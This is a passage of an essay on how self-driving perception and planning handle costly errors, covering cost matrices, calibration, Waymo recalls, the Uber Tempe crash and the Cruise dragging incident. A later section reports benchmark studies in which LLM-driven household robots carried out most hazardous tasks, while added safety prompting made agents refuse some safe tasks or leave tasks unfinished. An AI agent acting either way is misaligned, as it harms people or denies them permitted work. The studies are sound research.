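# Teaching perception systems which distinctions matter for safe action

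## Perception, categories and the cost of errors

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of the machine's surroundings. In a self-driving car, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second part, the planner, uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. The planner's only other information about the road comes from a map, so an error in the description can lead to a wrong action even if the planner works as designed.

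Most of these descriptions consist largely of named categories, such as "pedestrian", "bus" or "water", which engineers teach to a neural network with labelled examples. Engineers often score such a network by the share of labels it gets right, which counts every mistake equally. But a car that mistakes a child for a plastic bag may kill the child, while the reverse mistake causes an unnecessary stop. This raises the design questions of whether the description should consist of categories or of consequences for action, such as "safe to drive over", and how to make a learning system account for some errors being far worse than others.

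### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for a self-driving system as a sequence of modules. Perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts their positions over the next several seconds, planning works out a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The details of each hand-over between modules are public in Autoware, an open-source driving system, so a reader can follow a single object, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, through the whole sequence.

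The lidar returns a cloud of points, perhaps a few dozen of them from the pedestrian. A neural network uses the cloud to propose objects, each with a position, a size, a category and a score between 0 and 1. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default network covers a square extending 76.8 metres from the car on every side and keeps only objects that score at least 0.35. A tracker then matches the remaining objects from one moment to the next, gives the pedestrian an ID number, estimates a velocity and publishes the result ten times a second. The prediction step uses this track and the lanes on the map to predict the pedestrian's path.

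The planner receives the pedestrian as a short record instead of a set of points. Autoware's *Perception* lists the record's fields: a probability that the object exists, category labels with a probability for each, position and motion with their uncertainties, a shape, and several possible future paths with a confidence for each. The planner also receives all lidar points that do not belong to the ground, and a grid that gives the probability of an obstacle in each cell and marks cells no sensor can see as unknown. Neither of these two inputs includes categories.

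A planning module must then decide whether this record is a reason to stop. One such module, documented in Autoware's *Detection Area*, watches a zone marked on the map and stops the car if it finds an obstacle there. Its settings include a yes-or-no switch for each category and another for unlabelled lidar points. The module computes the distance the car needs to stop as v·t + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t is the response delay and a is the hardest permitted braking. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres. If the stop line is nearer than that, another setting determines whether the car drives through, brakes for the line anyway or stops beyond it.

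A second Autoware module, *Road User Stop*, is enabled by default for pedestrians and bicycles but not for motorcycles or unknown objects. The label alone can therefore determine whether an object with a given shape, position and speed triggers this module, although other modules may still stop the car.

### Categories or consequences

Those switches are the purest form of one answer to the first design question, in which the network learns categories and engineers attach the consequences afterwards, in the planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out a practical advantage: engineers can trace a failure to a particular module and replace it without rebuilding the rest. The same comparison also identifies a drawback, since a detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the surrounding context that might have changed the decision. *Planning-Oriented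 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that are "only weakly related to planning".

The alternative is to learn the consequences directly. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) described two established approaches to camera-based driving, one that parses the whole scene before deciding anything and one that maps an image straight to a driving action. They proposed an approach between the two, in which a network estimates a small number of quantities that bear directly on driving. They called these quantities affordances, a term for the actions that an object or surface makes possible for a particular agent.

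Working systems mix the two, sometimes within a single list. Autoware takes its labels from *ObjectClassification*, a message format for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. The list includes categories such as CAR, BUS and PEDESTRIAN, but also OVER_DRIVABLE, for something that "can be safely driven over", such as a leaf, and UNDER_DRIVABLE, for something like an overpass. These last two labels describe what a vehicle can do, and they may not hold for every vehicle. A small car may fit under a bridge that is too low for a lorry.

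Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines the approaches on a larger scale. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an internal representation trained end to end, so that the training signal from the driving task also shapes perception. Engineers keep explicit objects, attributes and road elements beside it, partly to check the system's output while it drives. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov justified the learned part in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* by saying that nobody can write down a list of variables that suffices for good driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, defended the explicit part in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He was talking about competitors, so he has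 a stake in the claim.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Any description a designer chooses can fail in two ways. The system can miss something that is present (a false negative) or report something that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm). A miss is harder for a planner to handle because the planner receives no report to act on. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors attach a confidence to each object they report but none to the areas where they report nothing, so it is too easy to treat "no object" as "safe".

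Decision theory handles the difference in gravity with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each action for each true state of the world. The standard treatment in machine learning is by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For a car with an object ahead that is either a child or a plastic bag, the simplest such table is this:

| | It is a child | It is a bag |
|---|---|---|
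| Brake | 0 | C_alarm |
| Drive on | C_miss | 0 |

The planner does not know which column it is in. It has only the sensor data x and a probability P(j given x) for each state j. The expected cost of an action i is its average cost over the states, weighted by those probabilities, and the rule is to choose the action for which this sum is smallest:

expected cost of i = sum over all j of P(j given x) × C(i, j)

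In this scheme, the perception system estimates the probabilities and the designer sets the costs. They are combined only when the system chooses an action, and the chosen action need not suit the most probable state. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost far more than an annoyed customer.

*The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, by Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, shows that always choosing the most probable label amounts to assigning the same cost to every error, including confusing a person with the road surface. If every error has cost λ, the expected cost of choosing label i for input x is λ × (1 − P(i given x)), which is smallest when P(i given x) is largest.

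With two actions and two states the rule shrinks to a single threshold. Let p be the probability that the object is a child. Braking costs C_alarm only if it is a bag, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_alarm. Driving on costs C_miss only if it is a child, which gives p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_alarm < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If both errors have the same cost, the threshold is one half, which standard two-class classifiers use implicitly. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

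Suppose, using invented numbers, that a miss costs 500 and a needless stop costs 1. The threshold for braking is then 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the perception system puts the object at 97% plastic bag and 3% child, driving on has an expected cost of 0.03 × 500 = 15, and braking has an expected cost of 0.97. The planner should therefore brake, even though "bag" is the right top label and the object will be a bag in 97 of every 100 such encounters.

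The zeros in the table can lead to a small error, because braking for a real child also takes time and reduces comfort. Elkan warns that people often build incoherent matrices by measuring some entries from one baseline and some from another. His general formula therefore uses two differences in cost, the amount braking adds when the road is clear and the amount driving on adds when it is not. If every stop has a cost of 1, needed or not, the threshold here moves from 1/501 to 1/500. The error would matter more if false alarms and misses were closer in cost.

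A larger difficulty is that the perception system may discard the 3% before the planner can weigh it. A detector that drops everything scoring below 0.35 will not pass on a pedestrian at 0.03. If its scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.35 would be right for a designer who thought a miss less than twice as bad as a false alarm. That reading is a little unfair to Autoware, whose planner also receives unlabelled obstacle points by a separate route. Still, a filter inside the perception system can settle the trade-off between misses and false alarms before the planner weighs them.

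### When 3% means 3%

The threshold rule also assumes that stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. In the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. They suggested that this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by raising the network's confidence.

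A field's name may not accurately describe its value. Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, the page for an older version of the detector, notes under its known limits that the field "existence_probability" holds the network's confidence, "not probability".

In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues measured a calibration error of 8.6% for a camera-based detector and 15.5% for a lidar-based one on ordinary city driving data. On artificially corrupted sensor data, the errors rose to 13.0% and 22.5%. Fitting a separate correction curve for each category reduced the errors on ordinary data to about 3% and 2%, but the same curves left errors of about 7% on the corrupted data. The group's own method, which also accounts for how similar an object is to those the network was trained on, improved on that only slightly. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear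 Weather?* (2026), detectors of the fast YOLO family did better, with errors at or below 3% in all the weather tested, while two other types of detector did worse outside their training conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that where calibration fails, confidence can be too high or too low, and the error can differ by category and object size, so no single correction will work.

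Even the good figures don't show that a detector's probabilities are accurate enough for a threshold of 0.2%, because an average gap of three percentage points is fifteen times the threshold. Beemelmanns and colleagues also scored only detections above cut-offs of 0.05 or higher, which is sensible for most purposes but excludes the whole range relevant to this decision. If a detector reports 0.1% where the true frequency is 1%, the car drives on at an expected cost of 5, when the expected cost of braking would have been 0.99.

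### The more accurate detector can be the worse one

The same invented costs also let us compare whole detectors. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 encounters with an object ahead, 100 involve a pedestrian, and the car brakes whenever the detector reports one.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 10 | 99.8% | 5,010 |
| Detector B | 1 | 200 | about 98% | 700 |

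B makes 201 errors and A makes only 20, yet B costs about a seventh as much. Accuracy is a poor guide here because pedestrians are rare. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would be right in 99% of these encounters, more often than B, but would cost 50,000. Stopping every time would cost 9,900, nearly twice as much as A.

B avoids nine misses but raises 190 extra false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a needless stop. The figure of 500 could therefore be much too high without changing the choice.

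Real detectors do not always match B's trade-off between misses and false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tuned the cut-off of a fixed camera detector to miss at most 20% of objects. A cut-off set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, and bringing that back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Many of those boxes would lie well away from the car's path and cause no stop, so the count overstates the problem for a planner. However, the 20% limit is also twenty times looser than B's record of one pedestrian missed in a hundred. Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set λ instead, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and keeping a detection when its calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 500, the threshold is again 1/501. This rule cannot recover an object that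 the network never proposes at any score.

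## Correct recognition followed by unsafe action

Calibration and cut-offs help accurate hazard reports reach the planner, but the car can still drive on after the planner receives one. Since December 2025, Waymo has described several such cases in recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These recalls change software or operating rules and don't require a trip to a garage. The filings are the most detailed public account of what went wrong inside the cars, but they are Waymo's account of its own failures, and most explain the mechanism in a sentence or two.

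### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of the incident.

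In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

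The feature predated the behaviour, which Waymo traced to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the system began to classify itself as impeding priority vehicles in encounters where it should have stayed still. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so recognition at first led to the right action. A moment later, a wrong prediction activated a second rule, which overrode the first.

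The cost comparison from decision theory helps to separate those two faults. Let q be the probability that the car is blocking the bus, C_block the cost of blocking it, and C_pass the average cost of driving past a bus that is loading children. Waiting has an expected cost of q × C_block, so moving is cheaper only when

q > C_pass / C_block

Since q cannot exceed 1, no prediction can justify moving if the planner penalizes passing the bus more than blocking it. A planner with penalties in that order would have stayed still despite the faulty predictions, at least in this situation. Waymo does not disclose whether its planner compares penalties in this way, but its remedy was new software that no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The August release may therefore have exposed a weakness in the priorities that better predictions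 had previously hidden.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Its engineers identified the problem in October while studying a rise in such events, and the company installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, before deciding on a recall. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional while a car drove past a bus. That is different from a car failing to see anything, but a child who steps out from behind a bus may leave no room to brake, which is why the law makes drivers wait.

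The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) followed up on that request for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

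### A wrong answer from a person

A later incident in Austin looked much the same from the street but had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the opposite side of the road with its red lights on and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

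The Waymo car then contacted remote assistance, whose workers advise the car but don't steer it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and another vehicle followed it. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped there, and none of the six crashed.

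In this case the label was wrong, and a worker had supplied it. The car had taken the safe action while the label was uncertain, but the worker's answer removed that uncertainty. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the worker gave that answer.

The design of the exchange matters as well as the mistake. Suppose the software considers it equally likely that the signals are active or inactive, and suppose remote workers give the wrong answer one time in a hundred in either case. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

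(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

or 1%. With the invented costs used earlier, where a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for staying still is about 0.2%. The car should therefore keep waiting, even after an answer from someone who is right 99% of the time. A second look at the bus or a second worker's opinion would be worth the delay, and a loading bus usually leaves soon anyway. A system that treats the answer as settling the matter gives the worker's "No" more weight than it deserves.

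### Did the correction work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether Waymo's school bus remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. It lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street.

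NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the correction, but this could be true even if the correction greatly reduced the weekly rate, because the later period was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers all of those weeks, slightly more than half of the incidents would fall after a correction that cut weekly incidents by three-quarters. A growing fleet would raise that share. The correction may also have been much less effective than that. Outsiders cannot calculate the reduction because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out.

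Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. This is a weaker claim than having committed no violations, because a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the event and an authority to issue a ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

The 12 citations in the original recall are also hard to turn into a meaningful rate. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, which would mean roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles over the seven weeks in question. But most of those miles involved no school bus. A more useful rate would be based on the number of times a car met a bus with its signals on, which Waymo's filing does not give. The filing also omits the rates for human drivers that the company's safety board considered before the recall. In the January incident, five of the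 six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, which suggests that the human rates are not negligible, but a single stop on one street is little evidence of how often people do this in general.

There is also no reason to assume that the later incidents share a cause. The January car had stopped and requested guidance, but a person gave it a wrong answer, and changing the rule about blocking priority vehicles would not have prevented that. NHTSA's query covers the causes of the later incidents. Until it reports, a count of cars passing buses combines errors in prediction, priority and human judgement.

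### Water the car had detected

The 2026 flood recall bears most directly on whether perception should report categories or consequences. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

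"Untraversable" describes the water by what the car can do with it, as advocates of affordances recommend. The software may compute something like this, or it may have output only "water" and Waymo chose the word afterwards. Either way, the car detected the danger and responded by slowing down when it needed to stop.

Slowing is often a sensible response to doubt, since it buys time for another look and softens an impact. It is a poor response to deep water. The following table uses invented costs to show why:

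| | Shallow water | Deep water |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down and continue | 0.2 | 400 |
| Continue at full speed | 0 | 500 |

If the probability of deep water is 5%, the expected loss is 1 for stopping, about 20 for slowing down, and 25 for continuing at full speed. Slowing down is better than continuing at full speed but still about twenty times as bad as stopping. The result would be different for a pothole, where a lower speed prevents most of the damage. A planner that slows down for every doubtful patch of road does not account for this difference between the two hazards.

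Waymo's filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" without explaining why, but it is compatible with two possible reasons. One is stopping distance. With the response delay and braking from the earlier Autoware example, a car needs about 73 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 31 metres from 25 mph, so at the higher speed it has to detect the water reliably from much further away. Longer-range detection would help with this. The other possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, which may have made the planner less likely to stop. Fixing that would require changing how the planner weighs the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing.

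The immediate remedy changed neither one. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, making them less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. This interim measure covered all 3,791 recalled vehicles. In its reply, NHTSA marked the final remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

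By September, Waymo was carrying passengers in San Antonio again. CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the company had updated its software to detect floodwater better and to adjust the car's route, but does not connect these updates with the remedy that NHTSA had asked for. Because the car in the April incident had detected the water, better detection alone seems unlikely to fix the problem, and the routing change is probably the more important update.

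Two months later, during a storm in San Francisco, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car that refuses to enter water and a car that stalls in it can both block a street, so we can't tell from the jams whether the planner had become more cautious. If it had, the jams were one drawback of that caution. A stopped car is far better than a car in a creek, but many stopped cars during a storm can delay ambulances, and a cost table that assigns 1 to every needless stop doesn't account for that.

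### Closed lanes and hidden officers

Waymo's freeway recalls are a less clear example, because the company does not fully separate recognition failures from decision failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described cars entering freeway construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

At least two kinds of event led to that recall. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo wrote that the cars had not recognised the signs, so these were ordinary misses. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some of them may have recognised the cones correctly but treated another hazard as worse. Waymo applied the "and/or" to all seven cars as a group, so nobody outside the company can tell which of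 them, if any, did this.

The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. The last change is useful because the car doesn't have to be certain before it slows down. All 3,871 affected vehicles that could drive without a human driver had the new software by 29 June.

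It was not enough, and Waymo reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Separately, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company withdrew from freeways nationwide, and a new recall of 4,488 vehicles followed. Waymo is still working on the remedy. Meanwhile, as with the floods, it is keeping its cars away from the situation instead of correcting how they respond to it.

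Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had recognised the directions while it could see the officer, but an instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer, so the car also has to remember it. Waymo has not published the mechanism, but a system that describes only what is currently visible would fail in this way.

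### Tempe, where the label kept changing

Lost memory played a better-documented part in the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the car's internal record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system mislabeled her, never classifying her as a pedestrian, but the record shows that the wrong label contributed to the crash indirectly, through lost memory.

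| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
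| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away. From 44 mph, a hard stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 28 metres, so the car had ample room to stop. She was crossing the lanes the whole time, but whenever her label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions that showed this and began tracking her as a new object. Without a history it could not work out a velocity, and it treated a newly labelled object as standing still. It also treated anything labelled "other" as static. When one label lasted long enough for a prediction, the system predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

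The correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its designers had not provided for jaywalking. A stable "pedestrian" label would at least have let the system predict her path from her observed motion. So would a stable "unknown object" label, if the software had kept the object's past positions and allowed unknown objects to move. For braking, a track of a person-sized object moving into the lane was more useful than the correct label.

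The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the system time to confirm the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. The car travelled nearly 20 metres during that second. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown.

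The pause trades misses against false alarms, but it is cruder than a probability threshold because it delays the response to every emergency, even when the evidence is strong enough to act on at once. In this case, the main loss of time came before the pause, when the tracker was repeatedly restarting and the car could still have avoided her. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 24 metres from her and needed 28 metres to stop, although earlier braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

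The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later removed the braking pause and changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its label changes, neither of which depends on recognising pedestrians more often.

### San Francisco, where the collision had the wrong label

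In the Cruise case, the perception system identified the objects correctly, but the software mislabelled an event. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. It braked but struck her, ran over her and came to a stop.

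After the crash, the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove about 20 feet to the side of the road with the woman underneath it, and she was seriously injured. Cruise described the misclassification in its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after this kind of collision. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and that the system had briefly detected them but had not classified or tracked them.

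Pulling over is usually a good response to a minor side impact, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The mistake was to choose an action based only on the most probable label. If a car has just hit something and has lost track of a pedestrian who was directly in front of it, the probability that she is under the car is well above zero. Staying still would block a lane, but moving could drag her. Under any plausible weighting of those harms, the car should have stayed where it was, even if "side impact" was the likelier label.

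### Are these simply planning faults?

One objection is that the school bus and flood cases were failures of the planner. On this view, if the car had recognised the bus and detected the water, a better camera or a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing, and what perception should report is irrelevant.

For the flood, most of the evidence supports that reply. The car had the relevant information but responded too weakly. But "potentially untraversable" doesn't specify the probable depth or the system's confidence, and a planner given either might have stopped the car. Waymo's filing doesn't rule out that this description was too vague to act on.

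The reply fits the school bus recall less well. The incidents began with a change in motion prediction, which sits between the detector and the planner. Either undoing that change or giving the bus a higher priority would have prevented them. Because these repairs are in different parts of the system, calling the problem a planning fault is partly a choice about where to fix it. Raising the priority is the better repair because predictions about other drivers will sometimes be wrong, and a rule that keeps the car still for a loading bus protects against all of those errors.

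The two recalls give little support to the idea that replacing categories with consequences will close the gap between recognition and safe action. In the Austin school bus incidents, a false conclusion about consequences, "I am blocking that vehicle," overrode a correct response to the bus. A perception system that reported "must not be passed" would have helped only if the planner had also given that report priority over clearing the way. In San Antonio, the car did not stop for water that Waymo itself called potentially untraversable. Tempe provides better support for the idea, because the software tied its expectations about movement to the label and lost track of the movement when the label changed.

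These cases show that a type of failure occurs, and sometimes how, but not how common it is compared with plain misrecognition. Investigators open files on failures, so there is no public record of the millions of times a car correctly recognised a bus and then waited. Companies also choose what to disclose and in how much detail. Waymo's recalls are prominent here partly because Waymo has thousands of cars on the road and files reports that outsiders can read.

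### Robots that can name a hazard

Simulated tests of robots avoid part of that problem, because researchers know how many hazardous situations they created. The robots in these tests use a large language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, to turn an instruction such as "heat the soup" into a sequence of actions.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series mostly measures judgement. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues asked models whether actions in everyday and hazardous situations were acceptable, and compared the answers with human judgements. The best setup gave the model a written set of rules, a "constitution", and its answers matched human judgements in 84.3% of cases. A successor by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), came closer to testing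 action. It turned real injury reports into images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, and tested whether models perceive the risk, reason about it and trigger an intervention. It also tested limits that depend on the robot, such as a box too heavy for it to lift. However, the model still only answers questions about the videos and has no task of its own to finish.

SafeAgentBench (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks for a simulated household robot, 450 hazardous and 300 safe, covering ten kinds of danger to people and property. An agent should refuse the hazardous tasks and carry out the rest. The most cautious agent tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and changing the language model behind an agent made little difference.

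A low refusal rate could mean that the model fails to recognise the danger. Yin and colleagues checked this in part by asking the model, before each action, whether the action was safe. Refusals of hazardous tasks rose considerably, so the model could recognise many of the dangers when asked but had not applied that knowledge while planning. The added question also made agents refuse some safe tasks, so it improved their judgement but also replaced some misses with false alarms.

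Refusal is only a small part of safety, since most household jobs are harmless if the robot takes the right precautions. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take these precautions in *IS-Bench*, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. The score depends on when the robot takes each precaution. For example, a robot cooking a meal has to move a cloth away from the stove before lighting the burner, and turn the burner off afterwards. Checking only the final state would miss that the robot moved the cloth too late, after it could have caught fire. Models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families often failed to take the necessary precautions. When instructed to reason about safety first, they did better on precautions but often left the task unfinished.

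These figures all come from models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The percentages also depend on which tasks the researchers wrote. A 10% refusal rate on 300 detailed hazardous tasks is a fair basis for comparing agents, but it does not show how often a household robot would do harm, because nobody has measured how often people give robots such instructions. In SafeAgentBench, the same model gave safer results when asked explicitly about the next action than when asked only to complete the task, and this comparison is the most relevant to the road cases.

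## Where the error costs come from

Every cost in the tables so far was invented. A designer who wants to use the expected-cost rule needs real figures, but no instrument measures how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop for a plastic bag, so people have to judge. They can write out the whole table, name the probability at which they would act, choose between finished detectors, or limit one kind of error. Each method requires a different judgement, and cars designed with different methods can behave differently once road conditions change.

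### Writing out the table

Chan and colleagues tried setting error costs directly for street scenes. They took a trained network that gives each pixel a probability for each of 19 classes, and changed only the final rule that turns those probabilities into a label. The usual rule picks the most probable class, which treats all errors as equally costly, so they argue that a team that never discusses costs has still chosen a cost matrix. The other textbook rule, maximum likelihood, gives an error a higher cost the rarer the true class is, whether or not that class matters for safety.

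To show how much depends on the choice, they wrote two deliberately lopsided matrices, using only powers of ten from 1 to 1,000. The "altruistic" matrix puts other road users first. The "egoistic" one considers only the passenger, who has more to fear from a wall than from a pedestrian. Four of the entries show the difference:

| True object | Label given | Altruistic cost | Egoistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
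| Person | Road | 1,000 | 10 |
| Road | Person | 1 | 10 |
| Person | Building | 100 | 1 |
| Building | Person | 1 | 1,000 |

If a pixel can only be person or road, a system using the altruistic matrix labels it "person" once the probability that it is a person reaches about 0.1%. With the egoistic matrix, that threshold is 50%, and it rises to 99.9% when the choice is between person and building.

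The next table gives the results for the part of the image that usually shows the road. Recall is the share of true person pixels labeled "person", and precision is the share of "person" labels that are right.

| Matrix | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% |
| All costs equal | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% |

Moving from equal costs to the altruistic matrix cuts the share of person pixels missed from 5% to 0.2%, but raises the number of pixels wrongly labelled "person" from about 11 to about 143 for every 100 labelled correctly. With the egoistic matrix, the system finds only 54.8% of person pixels on the pavement. Chan and colleagues also blended the three matrices in varying proportions and mapped the recall of each blend to show designers the compromises between the extremes.

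A network can miss some of a person's pixels without missing the person. Chan and colleagues found that the network mostly missed small parts of people, for example when someone stood behind a car or around a corner. That makes the 5% less alarming, though people in those places are also the ones likely to step out.

Whoever fills in the table must set many costs, 30 for six groups of classes and 342 for 19 separate classes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) identifies this quadratic growth as an obstacle to using cost matrices with many classes. The entries also interact. The altruistic matrix cut the precision for buildings in the road region from 81% to 23%, which must have been unintended. "Building" probably became a low-cost guess, since calling a patch of road a building costs 1 and calling a person road costs 1,000. Chan and colleagues chose their figures ad hoc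 and recommend none of them.

### Asking for a threshold

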